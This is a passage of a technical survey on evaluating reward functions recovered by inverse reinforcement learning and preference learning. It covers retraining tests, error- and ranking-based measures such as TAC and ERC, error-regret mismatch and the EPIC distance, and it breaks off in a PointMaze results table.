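Villin and colleagues also use the set of dynamics to collect better data, since as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough for a reward to transfer. Their algorithm first collects demonstrations in each environment, then in whichever one would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the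 demonstrator is optimal with a known amount of randomness. If the assumed amount is wrong, the guarantees still hold, but with an extra error term.

A poor transfer result can have more than one cause. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a method that learns from drivers on a closed test track and must then produce a policy for city streets. The paper distinguishes between error from estimating the reward on the track and error from learning how the streets work. Only the first is evidence against the recovered reward. The second disappears if the researcher can plan exactly in the new environment.

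Some transfer tests report only examples. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) learns a reward in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, then trains a policy on that reward with random wind added. It describes the policy as generally robust and shows example flights, some of which fail. These flights show that the reward can work in wind, but estimating the regret would require the policy's average true return and that of a policy trained on the true reward in the same wind.

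### Training a new policy from scratch

The *retraining test* freezes the final recovered reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch, and scores that policy by the true reward. Preference comparison and AIRL already train a policy alongside the reward, and its score is convenient to report. But that policy has trained on a series of changing rewards, so its success isn't necessarily due to the final one.

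Suppose a policy in the two-cell world learned to go to B while training on an early, accurate version of the reward, and the final version is the stay-put reward. Without further training, this policy still gets a return of 10 from A. A new policy trained only on the final reward never leaves A and gets a return of 0.

Ibarz and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Atari games in 2018, in a half-page section of a longer paper. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues made it their main subject in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), when most preference-learning papers reported results only for the policy trained alongside the reward. They call that policy the *sampler*, because it supplies the clips for comparison, and call the new policy trained on the learned reward the *relearner*. They argue that if only the sampler works, the method has learned a policy and not a reward.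 In their experiments, a simulated judge compared the clips and made noisy choices according to the true reward.

Their first experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for large control signals. Each reward-learning run had 50 rounds and 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips. They varied only the sampler's total training budget, from 1 million to 8 million steps, so a larger budget meant more training between rounds but the same number of comparisons. For each budget, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each result, giving 50 relearners per budget.

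With larger budgets, the samplers earned more true reward and the relearners earned less. A researcher who looked only at the samplers would have concluded that the extra training helped.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause is the data. In an example run with 8 million steps, nearly all the clips came from behaviour with high true reward, because the sampler quickly became good. The clips from a run with 1 million steps covered the range much more evenly. A reward network trained mostly on good running may not usefully guide a new policy that can barely move. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the clips independently of the budget.

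It also leaves open whether these rewards were wrong or just hard to learn from. A reward could have the right optimal policy and still give an untrained agent no guidance towards it, as (0, −17, 20, 3) does for a short-sighted optimiser. Both are failures for training new agents, but the difference matters to someone who wants to know what the judge values.

The second experiment avoids this ambiguity because its world, a 20-by-20 grid, is small enough to compute the relearner's policy directly from the frozen reward. A wall with a two-cell gap divides the grid into an inside and an outside, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. Each run used 2,500 comparisons of 30-step clips and 500,000 steps of sampler training. McKinney and colleagues used 20 random seeds to compare a single reward network with an ensemble of five, whose outputs they normalised and averaged.

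The samplers did about equally well in both conditions. With the ensemble, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. With a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. An average over the 20 seeds would not show this split.

The failures came from the outside half of the grid. The samplers rarely went there, so the data hardly constrained the reward in those cells, and a single network sometimes gave one of them a higher reward than any cell inside. The sampler never encountered the error, but the relearner's policy went straight to that cell. Five networks are unlikely to make the same error in the same cell, so averaging them lowers these false peaks.

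Longer sampler training didn't harm relearners in every environment. In a 10-by-10 room with a reward of 10 in one corner, it caused no significant decline in their performance, and they did slightly better than their samplers. The EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards still increased after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the room is so simple that the sampler either finds the best policy for the learned reward or fails to explore at all, making a gradual decline unlikely. They also caution that their true rewards were simple and that ensembles or shorter sampler training may not help in larger problems.

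Gleave and colleagues had found the same pattern in IRL. AIRL's own policies did reasonably well in a maze, but new policies trained on its rewards did badly.

### Retraining checks since 2023

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite the 2023 findings as the reason for their own retraining check. Their method learns a correction to a flawed reward written by a person. A simulated judge compares runs of a policy trained on the current reward with runs of a reference policy, and the method mainly lowers the reward for steps that the original reward overvalued.

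After the repair, they trained new policies with different random seeds. They also let training continue well beyond the number of steps that the method had used during the repair. They report three simulated tasks, with three seeds each:

| Task | Flaw in the original reward | New policies, usual training length | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed, so controlled cars block the on-ramp | Near-optimal | Same or better |
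| Pandemic lockdowns | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Near-optimal | Better |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment before the patient's health | Near-optimal | Eventually worse |

The repaired rewards therefore pass the basic retraining test, but the insulin reward fails a more demanding one. Further training probably produced behaviour that the repaired reward overvalues and the comparisons never covered. This explanation would be confirmed if the return under the repaired reward kept rising while the true return fell. If both fell, the training itself had become unstable.

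Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible for anyone who has to use such a reward, but it makes the reward's success depend on when training stops. It also doesn't establish how many steps would be safe for a different training algorithm.

Researchers can run the same test on language models by using a known reward model as the true reward. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on each of five reward models. In each case, they inferred a reward from how the trained model's responses differed from the original model's, then trained a fresh copy of the original on the inferred reward. They included this last step because a recovered reward can correlate well with the true one overall and still differ where it most affects training.

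In the paper's comparison of methods, the original model earned 2.15, the model trained on the true reward earned 4.55, and the retrained copy earned 4.41. The paper reports that the copy recovered 96–99% of the improvement, but these figures give 94%, a gain of 2.26 out of a possible 2.40. Dividing 4.41 by 4.55 gives 97%, but that includes the 2.15 the model earned before any training.

The same comparison shows that true return can rise substantially while policy mismatch barely changes. A model that only imitated the trained model's responses raised its true return from 2.15 to 3.78, but its KL divergence from the trained model fell only from 0.0458 to 0.0442.

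The retrained copies had the same starting model, training algorithm and settings as the models they were meant to match, so Beigi and colleagues' result is good evidence that the inferred rewards can reproduce the original training. The insulin task shows why a longer run would be a harder test.

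## Agreement with the true reward on sampled data

Training a policy on every recovered reward takes time, and the result depends on how well the training went. A researcher who knows the true reward can avoid both problems by collecting a fixed sample of steps or trajectories, scoring it with both rewards and measuring how closely the scores agree. This takes little compute, but the measured agreement depends on the sample, and several of the measures penalise differences that have no effect on behaviour.

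### Error per step

The simplest measure is the *mean error per transition*, or test error. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied what it can guarantee. In a summary of the paper, its first author, Lukas Fluri, defines it as

error = average over D of |R̂ − R| / (max R − min R),

where R is the true reward, R̂ the recovered reward and D the distribution of steps in the sample.

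In the two-cell world the true reward ranges from 0 to 1, so the denominator is 1. If the sample contains all four steps equally often, the error is 5 for the shaped reward, 0.25 for the cycling reward and 1 for the negated reward. These are the earlier L1 distances divided by four, so they rank the rewards just as badly. The denominator corrects for the units of the true reward, but not for a difference in scale between the true and inferred rewards, so the trebled reward has the same error as the negated reward.

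Mean error makes sense for a method that is meant to reproduce the true reward's values, but many methods aren't. For example, *FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent with minus the predicted time to a goal state, as a fraction of a trajectory's length. Such a reward could lead to the right behaviour even if its values were far from those of the task's own reward.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

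Preference methods learn from pairs of clips, so researchers can test them on pairs held out of training. *Comparison accuracy* is the share of these pairs in which the recovered reward gives the preferred clip the higher return. Researchers can also measure the cross-entropy loss, which these methods usually minimise in training. It is the average of −log(predicted probability of the judge's choice).

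Multiplying a reward by a positive constant can change its loss but not its accuracy. Suppose two clips have true returns of 3 and 1, and a Boltzmann judge prefers the first clip 88% of the time. The true reward ranks the first clip higher, so it matches the judge's choice in 88% of such comparisons, and no other reward can do better. Trebling the reward leaves the ranking and the accuracy unchanged. But the predicted probability that the judge will choose the first clip rises to 99.8%, and this overconfidence raises the expected loss from 0.37 to 0.72.

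Shaping can change both. Gleave and colleagues note that over a clip of T steps, from state s₀ to state s_T, shaping adds γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the discounted return. The first term shrinks to nothing over an infinite trajectory, but a clip may last only a second or two. Compare these two clips in the two-cell world:

| Clip | True return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| A to B to A | 1 | 1 |
| A to A to B | 0.9 | 9 |

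The two rewards disagree about which clip is better, although they rank all policies the same way. Shaping is guaranteed to leave comparison accuracy unchanged only if the clips in each pair have the same length, start state and end state. Otherwise, a reward can lose accuracy without leading to worse behaviour.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, so misranking two clips whose true returns differ by 0.01 lowers it as much as misranking two that differ by 10.

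### Correlation of episode returns

Some researchers have plotted the returns of sampled episodes under one reward against their returns under another. Gleave and colleagues turned this into a measure called *episode return correlation* (ERC), which they used as a baseline for their own distance. If ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of returns, then

ERC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

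The distance is 0 if one list is an increasing linear function of the other, 0.71 if the two are uncorrelated and 1 if one is a decreasing linear function of the other. Multiplying a list by a positive number or adding the same constant to every entry doesn't change the correlation, so scaling doesn't affect ERC. Shaping doesn't affect it either if it shifts every return by the same amount, as it does when all episodes start in the same state and never end.

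This no longer holds when starting states vary. The table shows four endless episodes in the two-cell world, two starting in each cell. It includes the shaped reward, with Φ(B) = 10, and a second version with Φ(B) = 100.

| Episode | True | Shaped, Φ(B) = 10 | Shaped, Φ(B) = 100 | Cycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start in A, go to B and stay | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Start in A and stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
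| Start in B and stay | 10 | 0 | −90 | 0 |
| Start in B, go to A and stay | 0 | −10 | −100 | 0 |
| Correlation with true returns | 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| ERC distance from true reward | 0 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

Both shaped rewards are equivalent to the true reward, so their distance from it should be 0. But the second has a larger measured distance than the cycling reward.

Within each starting cell, the shaped rewards reproduce the true gap of 10 between returns exactly. But shaping lowers both returns from B, which reduces the correlation with the true returns. In a less balanced sample with only the second and third episodes, the correlation for Φ(B) = 100 falls to −1, the same as for the negated reward.

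A researcher can avoid this by starting every episode in the same state, or by computing a separate correlation for each starting state. The second option fails in large tasks, where the same state may never occur twice. In Gleave and colleagues' comparison of distances, ERC took little computation to estimate and predicted how similar the trained policies would be, but it was highly sensitive to the choice of sample.

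### Ranking trajectories

The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC) compares only the order of the returns. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced it to measure how well a reward matches a person's preferences, but the true reward can supply the reference ranking instead. TAC is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

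TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the recovered reward, and Y₀ those tied only in the reference ranking. The TAC is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Without ties, it equals twice the comparison accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 75% gives a TAC of 0.5.

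Take five trajectories in the two-cell world, all starting in A:

| Trajectory | True return | Cycling return |
|---|---|---|
| V: go to B and stay | 10 | 1 |
| W: wait one step, then go to B and stay | 9 | 0.9 |
| X: alternate between the cells | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Y: go to B, return to A and stay | 1 | 1 |
| Z: stay in A | 0 | 0 |

Five trajectories make ten pairs. The cycling reward agrees with the true reward on six of them: VW, VZ, WZ, XY, XZ and YZ. It reverses three (VX, WX and WY) and ties V with Y. So P = 6, Q = 3, X₀ = 1 and Y₀ = 0, and

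TAC = (6 − 3) / √(10 × 9) = 0.32.

The shaped reward scores 1 on these trajectories and the negated reward scores −1. The cycling reward has a Pearson correlation of only 0.15, because Pearson correlation depends on the size of the gaps between returns as well as their order, and X's return is far above the rest.

Muslimani and colleagues proved that, over infinite trajectories, positive scaling never changes TAC. Shaping never changes it if the two members of each pair have the same distribution of starting states. If the distributions differ, some choice of potential can reverse a preference. In the ERC example, the reward with Φ(B) = 100 has a TAC of 0.41 over all pairs, but a TAC of 1 over only the two pairs whose members start in the same cell.

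| Measure | Does scaling the recovered reward change it? | When is it safe from shaping? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | Yes | Never |
| Cross-entropy loss | Yes | Clips in a pair have equal length, the same start and the same end |
| Comparison accuracy | No | As for cross-entropy loss |
| ERC | No | All episodes start in the same state and are infinite |
| TAC | No | Both members of a pair start alike and are infinite |

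Next-state redistribution can change all five because they score individual outcomes. TAC can account for this because it can also rank probability distributions over trajectories by their expected returns.

Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which a car can drive safely (return 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A drive with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A person would probably rank it below. If so, one of the six pairs among these four options is in the wrong order, and TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

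If the person ranked only the three certain outcomes, TAC would be 1 and the problem would go unnoticed. Changing the crash return to −100 would keep those outcomes in the same order, but the risky drive would average −1 and rank below parking. A perfect TAC on single trajectories therefore doesn't guarantee the right choice under risk.

Measured agreement also depends on which trajectories are sampled. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, a four-by-four grid in which an agent looks for food and water, scores from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with scores from 1,200. This is encouraging for small tasks, but larger tasks may have many more ways for an agent to go wrong.

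### TAC in recent work

Two small user studies suggest that a higher TAC tends to go with better policies. In the 2025 paper, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without TAC and 93% with it.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the six people who saw TAC and in 20% for the five who didn't. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

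The same paper turns TAC into a training objective called *Soft-TAC*. It replaces each pair's agreement or disagreement with y·tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the predicted returns and y is 1 or −1 depending on which trajectory the judge prefers. This value changes smoothly with the reward, unlike a count of pairs, so it can be used to train a neural network. A method trained this way needs separate pairs for testing, since a high TAC on its training pairs shows only that the training worked.

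Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, report both TAC and policy returns, so one can check whether they agree. Their method, R4, learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". They compare it with three preference methods (PEBBLE, SURF and QPA) and an earlier rating method, RbRL, on simulated robots. The true reward supplies the ratings and preferences. Each cell gives TAC, followed by the final true return:

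| Method | Walker, walking | Cheetah, running | Humanoid, standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.72; 737 | 0.60; 748 | 0.63; 537 |
| QPA | 0.65; 627 | 0.81; 502 | 0.15; 6 |
| SURF | 0.54; 367 | 0.84; 496 | 0.16; 5 |
| PEBBLE | 0.47; 246 | 0.88; 464 | 0.35; 30 |
| RbRL | 0.26; 77 | 0.02; 111 | −0.01; 5 |

On the walker, TAC and return put the five methods in exactly the same order. On the cheetah, RbRL is last by both measures, but the order of the other four is completely reversed. If we apply Kendall's formula to the methods themselves, the agreement between TAC and return is 1 for the walker, −0.2 for the cheetah and 0.6 for the humanoid. (The humanoid figure means little, since three of the methods barely earned anything.)

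The choice of trajectories may explain the cheetah result. Kharyal and colleagues calculated TAC on trajectories encountered during training. If each method's score came from its own agent's trajectories, the scores aren't directly comparable. An agent that soon learns to run well produces many similar trajectories, which are harder to rank than a mixture of good and bad ones. The returns aren't a reliable measure of the learned rewards either, because they come from policies trained while the rewards were still being learned. Scoring every method on the same trajectories and training new agents on the final rewards would show whether TAC or the returns were misleading.

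Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use TAC instead of training policies. Their method, EARS, never needs to run the environment. It learns from preferences between imagined trajectories, which are lists of totals such as the number of critical cases and the strictness of a lockdown. They tested it on pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks, and calculated TAC from 500 real trajectories with a shared starting state.

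They made this choice partly because training any policy in these tasks takes substantial resources, and finding an optimal one is intractable because the tasks are long and have continuous states. They also argue that TAC better fits their aim, which is to produce rewards that match the true one, whether or not those rewards are good for training. A policy's return depends only on the behaviour that the reward ranks highest, while TAC reflects how the reward ranks everything in the sample.

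TAC separated the methods on some tasks. On one of the two true rewards in the insulin task, EARS reached a TAC of 0.85 using preferences labelled by a language model that had read a realistic description of the goals. A language model that wrote the reward directly from the same description reached 0.27. On one of the traffic rewards, the two approaches were nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.94.

The 500 trajectories came from successive stages of a policy being trained on the true reward. They probably range in quality from poor to good, but they don't show what an agent would do after optimising the recovered reward. This matters particularly for the insulin task, because in earlier work by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, the repaired reward looked good until training ran for longer.

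In another EARS experiment, the preferences came from the true reward. The true reward can't score imagined trajectories, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a substitute judge to its ranking of the same 500 test trajectories. TAC is therefore not a fully independent test in that experiment.

### Low error can lead to high regret

Sampled data reflect the policy that produced them, and an agent that optimises the recovered reward may behave quite differently. The recovered reward can therefore have low error on the data while a policy optimised for it has high regret, a problem Fluri and colleagues call *error-regret mismatch*.

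Suppose a method recovers (1.01, 1, 0, 1), which is the true reward except that staying in A earns 1.01 instead of 0. If only 1% of the sampled steps are stays in A, the mean error is 0.0101. But under the recovered reward, an agent that starts in A gets 10.1 for staying there forever and 10 for going to B, so it stays and gets a true return of 0, the worst possible. Comparison accuracy and TAC can also miss this error, because the two rewards agree perfectly on any set of trajectories in which the agent never stays in A.

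To study when this can happen, Fluri and colleagues divide regret by the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so that it lies between 0 and 1. They fix a permitted error ε and a regret limit L. A data distribution D is *safe* if every policy that is optimal for a reward with error at most ε under D has regret below L. D is unsafe if even one such reward has an optimal policy with regret of L or more.

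Their first result is positive. If D gives every combination of state and action some probability, then a small enough error guarantees low regret. The summary by Lukas Fluri gives a sufficient condition:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (smallest probability in D) × L,

where J is the true return of a policy and "range" means the largest value minus the smallest.

Suppose 97% of the data are stays in B and the other three steps make up 1% each. For an agent that starts in A, returns range from 0 to 10. Setting L = 1, which rules out only the worst policy, gives a limit of 0.1/√2 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.0071. The exact limit is 0.01, because the smallest change that makes staying in A optimal is raising its reward from 0 to 1. The formula is therefore too strict by a factor of √2, which is the maximum possible.

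The difficulty comes from the smallest probability, which is at most one in a million in a task with a million combinations of state and action. With the other numbers unchanged, the error would have to be below 0.0000007, which could take an impractical amount of training to reach.

In practice, a researcher has some achievable error in mind and wants to know whether it is low enough. The second result is that for any fixed ε, some data distributions allow high regret, including realistic ones. It is enough that there is a bad policy, with a regret of at least L, whose steps make up less than a fraction ε of the data. The proof constructs a misleading reward:

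1. Keep the true reward everywhere except on the steps that the bad policy takes.
2. On those steps, raise the reward to the highest value that the true reward has anywhere.
3. The bad policy now earns the maximum at every step, so it is optimal for the new reward.
4. No value has changed by more than the range of R, and the changed steps have a total probability below ε, so the mean error is also below ε.

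For example, with ε = 0.02, any sample from the two-cell world is unsafe if fewer than 2% of its steps are stays in A.

Sometimes no data distribution is safe. Suppose there are 100 bad policies and no two share a step. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one policy's steps make up no more than 1% of the data, however the researcher collects it. Fluri and colleagues argue that chatbots may come close to this situation, because a harmful answer can be written in many ways, such as in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the training data can't cover all of them well.

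For a given task, D is safe exactly when its probabilities satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Fluri and colleagues derived these inequalities exactly, but computing them requires the true reward and the transition probabilities, so the test works only in toy problems.

### What regularising the policy changes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of language models usually train the policy to maximise the learned reward minus a penalty. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training. Behaviour that is unusual for the reference policy therefore needs a larger reward to offset the penalty.

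Both results still hold in a modified form. If D covers everything and the reference policy isn't already the best choice under the true reward and the penalty, a small enough error guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy, though its regret may still be high. The negative result now requires the bad behaviour to be rarer in the data than before, because the error in the reward must also outweigh the penalty.

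An example with a single prompt shows why the penalty may not be enough. Suppose ordinary answers have a true reward of 1, one harmful answer has a true reward of 0, and the reference policy gives the harmful answer with probability one in a million. With λ = 1, the best policy under the penalty chooses each answer in proportion to its reference probability times exp(R̂). For the harmful answer to reach 99%, its recovered reward must be about 19.4 instead of 0. That error adds only 19.4 × 0.000001, or about 0.00002, to the mean error under the reference policy. If the comparison data also come from the reference policy, only about two pairs in a million include the harmful answer, so held-out accuracy would hardly change.

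Making the harmful answer rarer makes the problem worse. As the answer's probability falls, the mistake's weight in the average shrinks in proportion, while the reward needed to overcome the penalty grows only with the logarithm of 1/probability. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that, in RLHF, data from the reference policy are unsafe if every prompt has at least one sufficiently bad and sufficiently unlikely answer.

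These worst-case results show that a misleading reward exists, but not that a training method is likely to find it. Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case and that nobody has yet established how many of the errors seen in practice have this cause. He considers the results weak evidence that current techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use.

Such errors can also arise without anyone constructing them, like the false peaks in McKinney and colleagues' grid. Averaging several networks lowered those peaks, so the choice of training method may make the worst case less likely. A test sample can reveal a false peak only if it includes the cell where the peak occurs. The surest way to find false peaks is to train a policy on the recovered reward and see where it goes, but these measures were meant to avoid that extra training.

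## The EPIC distance and the choice of transitions to compare

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave and colleagues introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that requires no policy training and stays the same when either reward is shaped or rescaled. EPIC converts each reward to a standard form, then correlates the two forms over a set of transitions that the researcher chooses. With a bad choice, a reward that leads to terrible behaviour can have a distance of almost zero from the true reward.

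### How canonicalisation removes shaping

Mapping every shaped version of a reward to one standard representative is called *canonicalisation*. It starts from the average reward for leaving each state. Choose a distribution D_S over states and a distribution D_A over actions. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when the action comes from D_A and the next state comes from D_S, and let m̄ be the average of m(s) over D_S. The canonical reward for going from s to s' by action a is

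C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γm̄.

The terms γm(s') − m(s) are potential shaping with m as the potential, and the last term is a constant, so the canonical reward orders policies the same way as the original.

Suppose someone has already shaped R by adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s). This changes m(s) by γΦ̄ − Φ(s), where Φ̄ is the average potential. The change in −m(s) therefore cancels the −Φ(s) in the shaping, and the change in γm(s') cancels the γΦ(s'). The leftover constants are γ²Φ̄ from γm(s'), −γΦ̄ from −m(s), and γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ from −γm̄. They add up to zero because the starting states and next states come from the same distribution.

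In the two-cell world, let both distributions be uniform. Under the shaped reward (0, 10, −10, 0), the average reward is 5 for leaving A and −5 for leaving B, so m̄ is 0:

- A to A: 0 + 4.5 − 5 = −0.5
- A to B: 10 − 4.5 − 5 = 0.5
- B to A: −10 + 4.5 + 5 = −0.5
- B to B: 0 − 4.5 + 5 = 0.5

Under the true reward, the average reward for leaving either cell is 0.5. Canonicalisation just subtracts 0.5 from the reward for every step, which gives the same four numbers.

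In the canonical form, as Gleave and colleagues describe it in their slides, the average reward for leaving any state is zero. In the two-cell world this leaves only two free numbers, the gap between the two choices in each cell. These gaps carry the same information as the two departure costs, so canonicalisation has removed only the shaping. If c₁ is the cost of staying once in A and c₂ the cost of leaving B once, the gap in A is 1.45c₁ − 0.45c₂ and the gap in B is 0.45c₁ + 0.55c₂.

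### From canonical rewards to a distance

The *coverage distribution* D is the distribution of steps on which we compare the two canonical rewards. If ρ is their Pearson correlation over D, then

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

This is the ERC formula applied to the canonical rewards of single steps, and positive scaling again makes no difference. With all four steps equally likely, the results are:

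| Reward | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B | Correlation with true | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cycling | −0.275 | 0.275 | 0.225 | −0.225 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Stay-put | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Negated | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |

For the cycling reward, the dot product of its canonical values with those of the true reward is 0.05. The two vectors have lengths 0.5025 and 1, so the correlation is 0.05/0.5025, or 0.10, and the EPIC distance is √(0.90/2) = 0.67.

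As with ERC, unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 means a correlation of only 0.5, and the distance has to fall to 0.1 for the correlation to reach 0.98.

EPIC is also stricter than regret. The earlier reward with a penalty for leaving B, (0, 1, −5, 1), has a regret of 0 but an EPIC distance of 0.53, because it ranks the other policies differently.

EPIC is a *pseudometric*, meaning it is symmetric, satisfies the triangle inequality, and can be zero between two different but equivalent rewards. The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to evaluate, because a benchmark's designers could fit a proxy once that is easier to evaluate. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward, a recovered reward that is 0.20 from the proxy is at most 0.25 from the true reward.

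### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions,

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖ / (1 − γ) × EPIC distance,

where ‖R‖ is the root mean square of the true reward. The constant K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the optimal policies for the two rewards. At every moment, neither policy may take any step with more than K times the probability that D gives it. If D omits a step that either policy takes, no finite K exists and the bound guarantees nothing.

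The 16 comes from three parts of the proof:

1. Rescale both canonical rewards to length 1. The average absolute difference between them is then at most 2 times the EPIC distance.
2. A policy takes each step at most K times as often as D includes it. Its returns under the two rescaled rewards therefore differ by at most K/(1 − γ) times that average difference. The argument has to cover both optimal policies, which gives another factor of 2.
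3. Converting the result back to the units of the true reward multiplies it by at most 4‖R‖.

In the two-cell world with uniform coverage, each step has probability 0.25 and the optimal policy may take one of them with certainty, so K = 4. The root mean square of the true reward is 0.71. The bound on regret is therefore 16 × 4 × 0.71 × 10 ≈ 453 times the distance. For the cycling reward the bound is 304, although its regret from A is 4.74 and no policy can lose more than 10. The bound is informative only for distances below about 0.022, and K can be far larger in environments with more states.

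Its value is mainly qualitative. As the distance approaches zero, the regret must too, under any transition probabilities for which D still covers the optimal policies. A retraining test, by contrast, measures regret only in the environment where the researcher runs it.

No distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because regret is always zero where actions make no difference. Yu and colleagues note that the later STARC distances, which account for the environment's dynamics, bound regret both above and below.

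### Estimating EPIC, and a costlier alternative

In a small environment, one can calculate every average exactly. For larger environments, Gleave and colleagues draw a batch of steps from D and a separate batch of states and actions from D_S and D_A. For each step, they estimate m(s) and m(s') by averaging over the second batch. They leave out m̄ because adding a constant to every value doesn't change a correlation. Their main experiments use 32,768 samples in each batch, which requires about a billion evaluations of each reward.

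*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* compares EPIC with a more direct approach, *Nearest Point in Equivalence Class* (NPEC). NPEC searches the rewards equivalent to the recovered one for the closest to the true reward, and measures the Lp distance between those two. It divides this by the distance the same procedure gives for a reward of zero everywhere, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

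In the two-cell world, using L2 and weighting the four steps equally, NPEC gives 0 for the shaped reward, 0.997 for the cycling reward and 1 for the negated reward. The last two distances are almost identical because the search can shrink any reward towards zero, so no reward can score worse than the zero reward. Gleave and colleagues found the same crowding in a three-by-three grid, where one reward was between 0.98 and 1.0 from all the others by NPEC, and between 0.66 and 1.0 by EPIC.

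The search is also expensive. In a continuous environment the potential has to be a neural network, and the researcher must train it by gradient descent for every pair of rewards. Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among five rewards for PointMass, a task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the centre:

| Method | Running time | Widest 95% confidence interval |
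|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 4,096 samples per batch | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, 32,768 samples per batch | 1 hour 52 minutes | 0.006 |
| NPEC | 8 hours 16 minutes | 0.316 |
| Training policies on all five rewards | 4 hours 6 minutes | Not given |

(The main text of the paper gives 31 hours for NPEC. By either figure, it took longer than training the policies it was meant to replace.)

NPEC's search can also stop before it finds the nearest reward. For one pair of equivalent rewards in PointMass, it returned 0.58, while EPIC returned less than 0.001.

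### Path and Cliff

The grid rewards Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds, but different optimal policies when moves can slip. Gleave and colleagues calculated an EPIC distance of 0.27 between them, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85. They used a coverage distribution in which every state-action pair was equally likely and no move slipped.

EPIC can distinguish the two rewards even if the agent never slips, because D includes deliberate moves over the edge, which no sensible policy would make. In the same grid, a reward called Sparse and a shaped, rescaled version called Dense look quite different square by square, but their EPIC distance is 0.

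A distance of 0.27 establishes only that the two rewards aren't equivalent. It doesn't identify which changes of dynamics would matter or measure how much return the agent would lose.

### Learned rewards in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues then tested whether EPIC could predict how well policies trained on learned rewards would perform. They used PointMaze, a simulated task from Fu and colleagues' work on AIRL in which a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal, and a second version of the maze with the wall moved. A policy trained in the original maze runs straight into the moved wall, but the true reward is still a good guide in the second maze.

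They learned four rewards from simulated data:

- *Regression* fitted a network directly to the true reward of sampled steps. This is a best case, since real applications rarely have such labels.
- *Preference comparison* learned from choices between clips of five steps.
- *AIRL, state-only* learned from 100,000 steps of an expert's behaviour, with a reward that could depend only on the state.
- *AIRL, state-action* used the same demonstrations, with a reward that could also depend on the action.

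They measured each reward's distance from the true one under three coverage distributions, which came from a policy that acts at random, an expert, and a mixture that switches between the two with probability 0.05 at each step. To measure returns, they trained new policies on each finished reward with nine random seeds per maze. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
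|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
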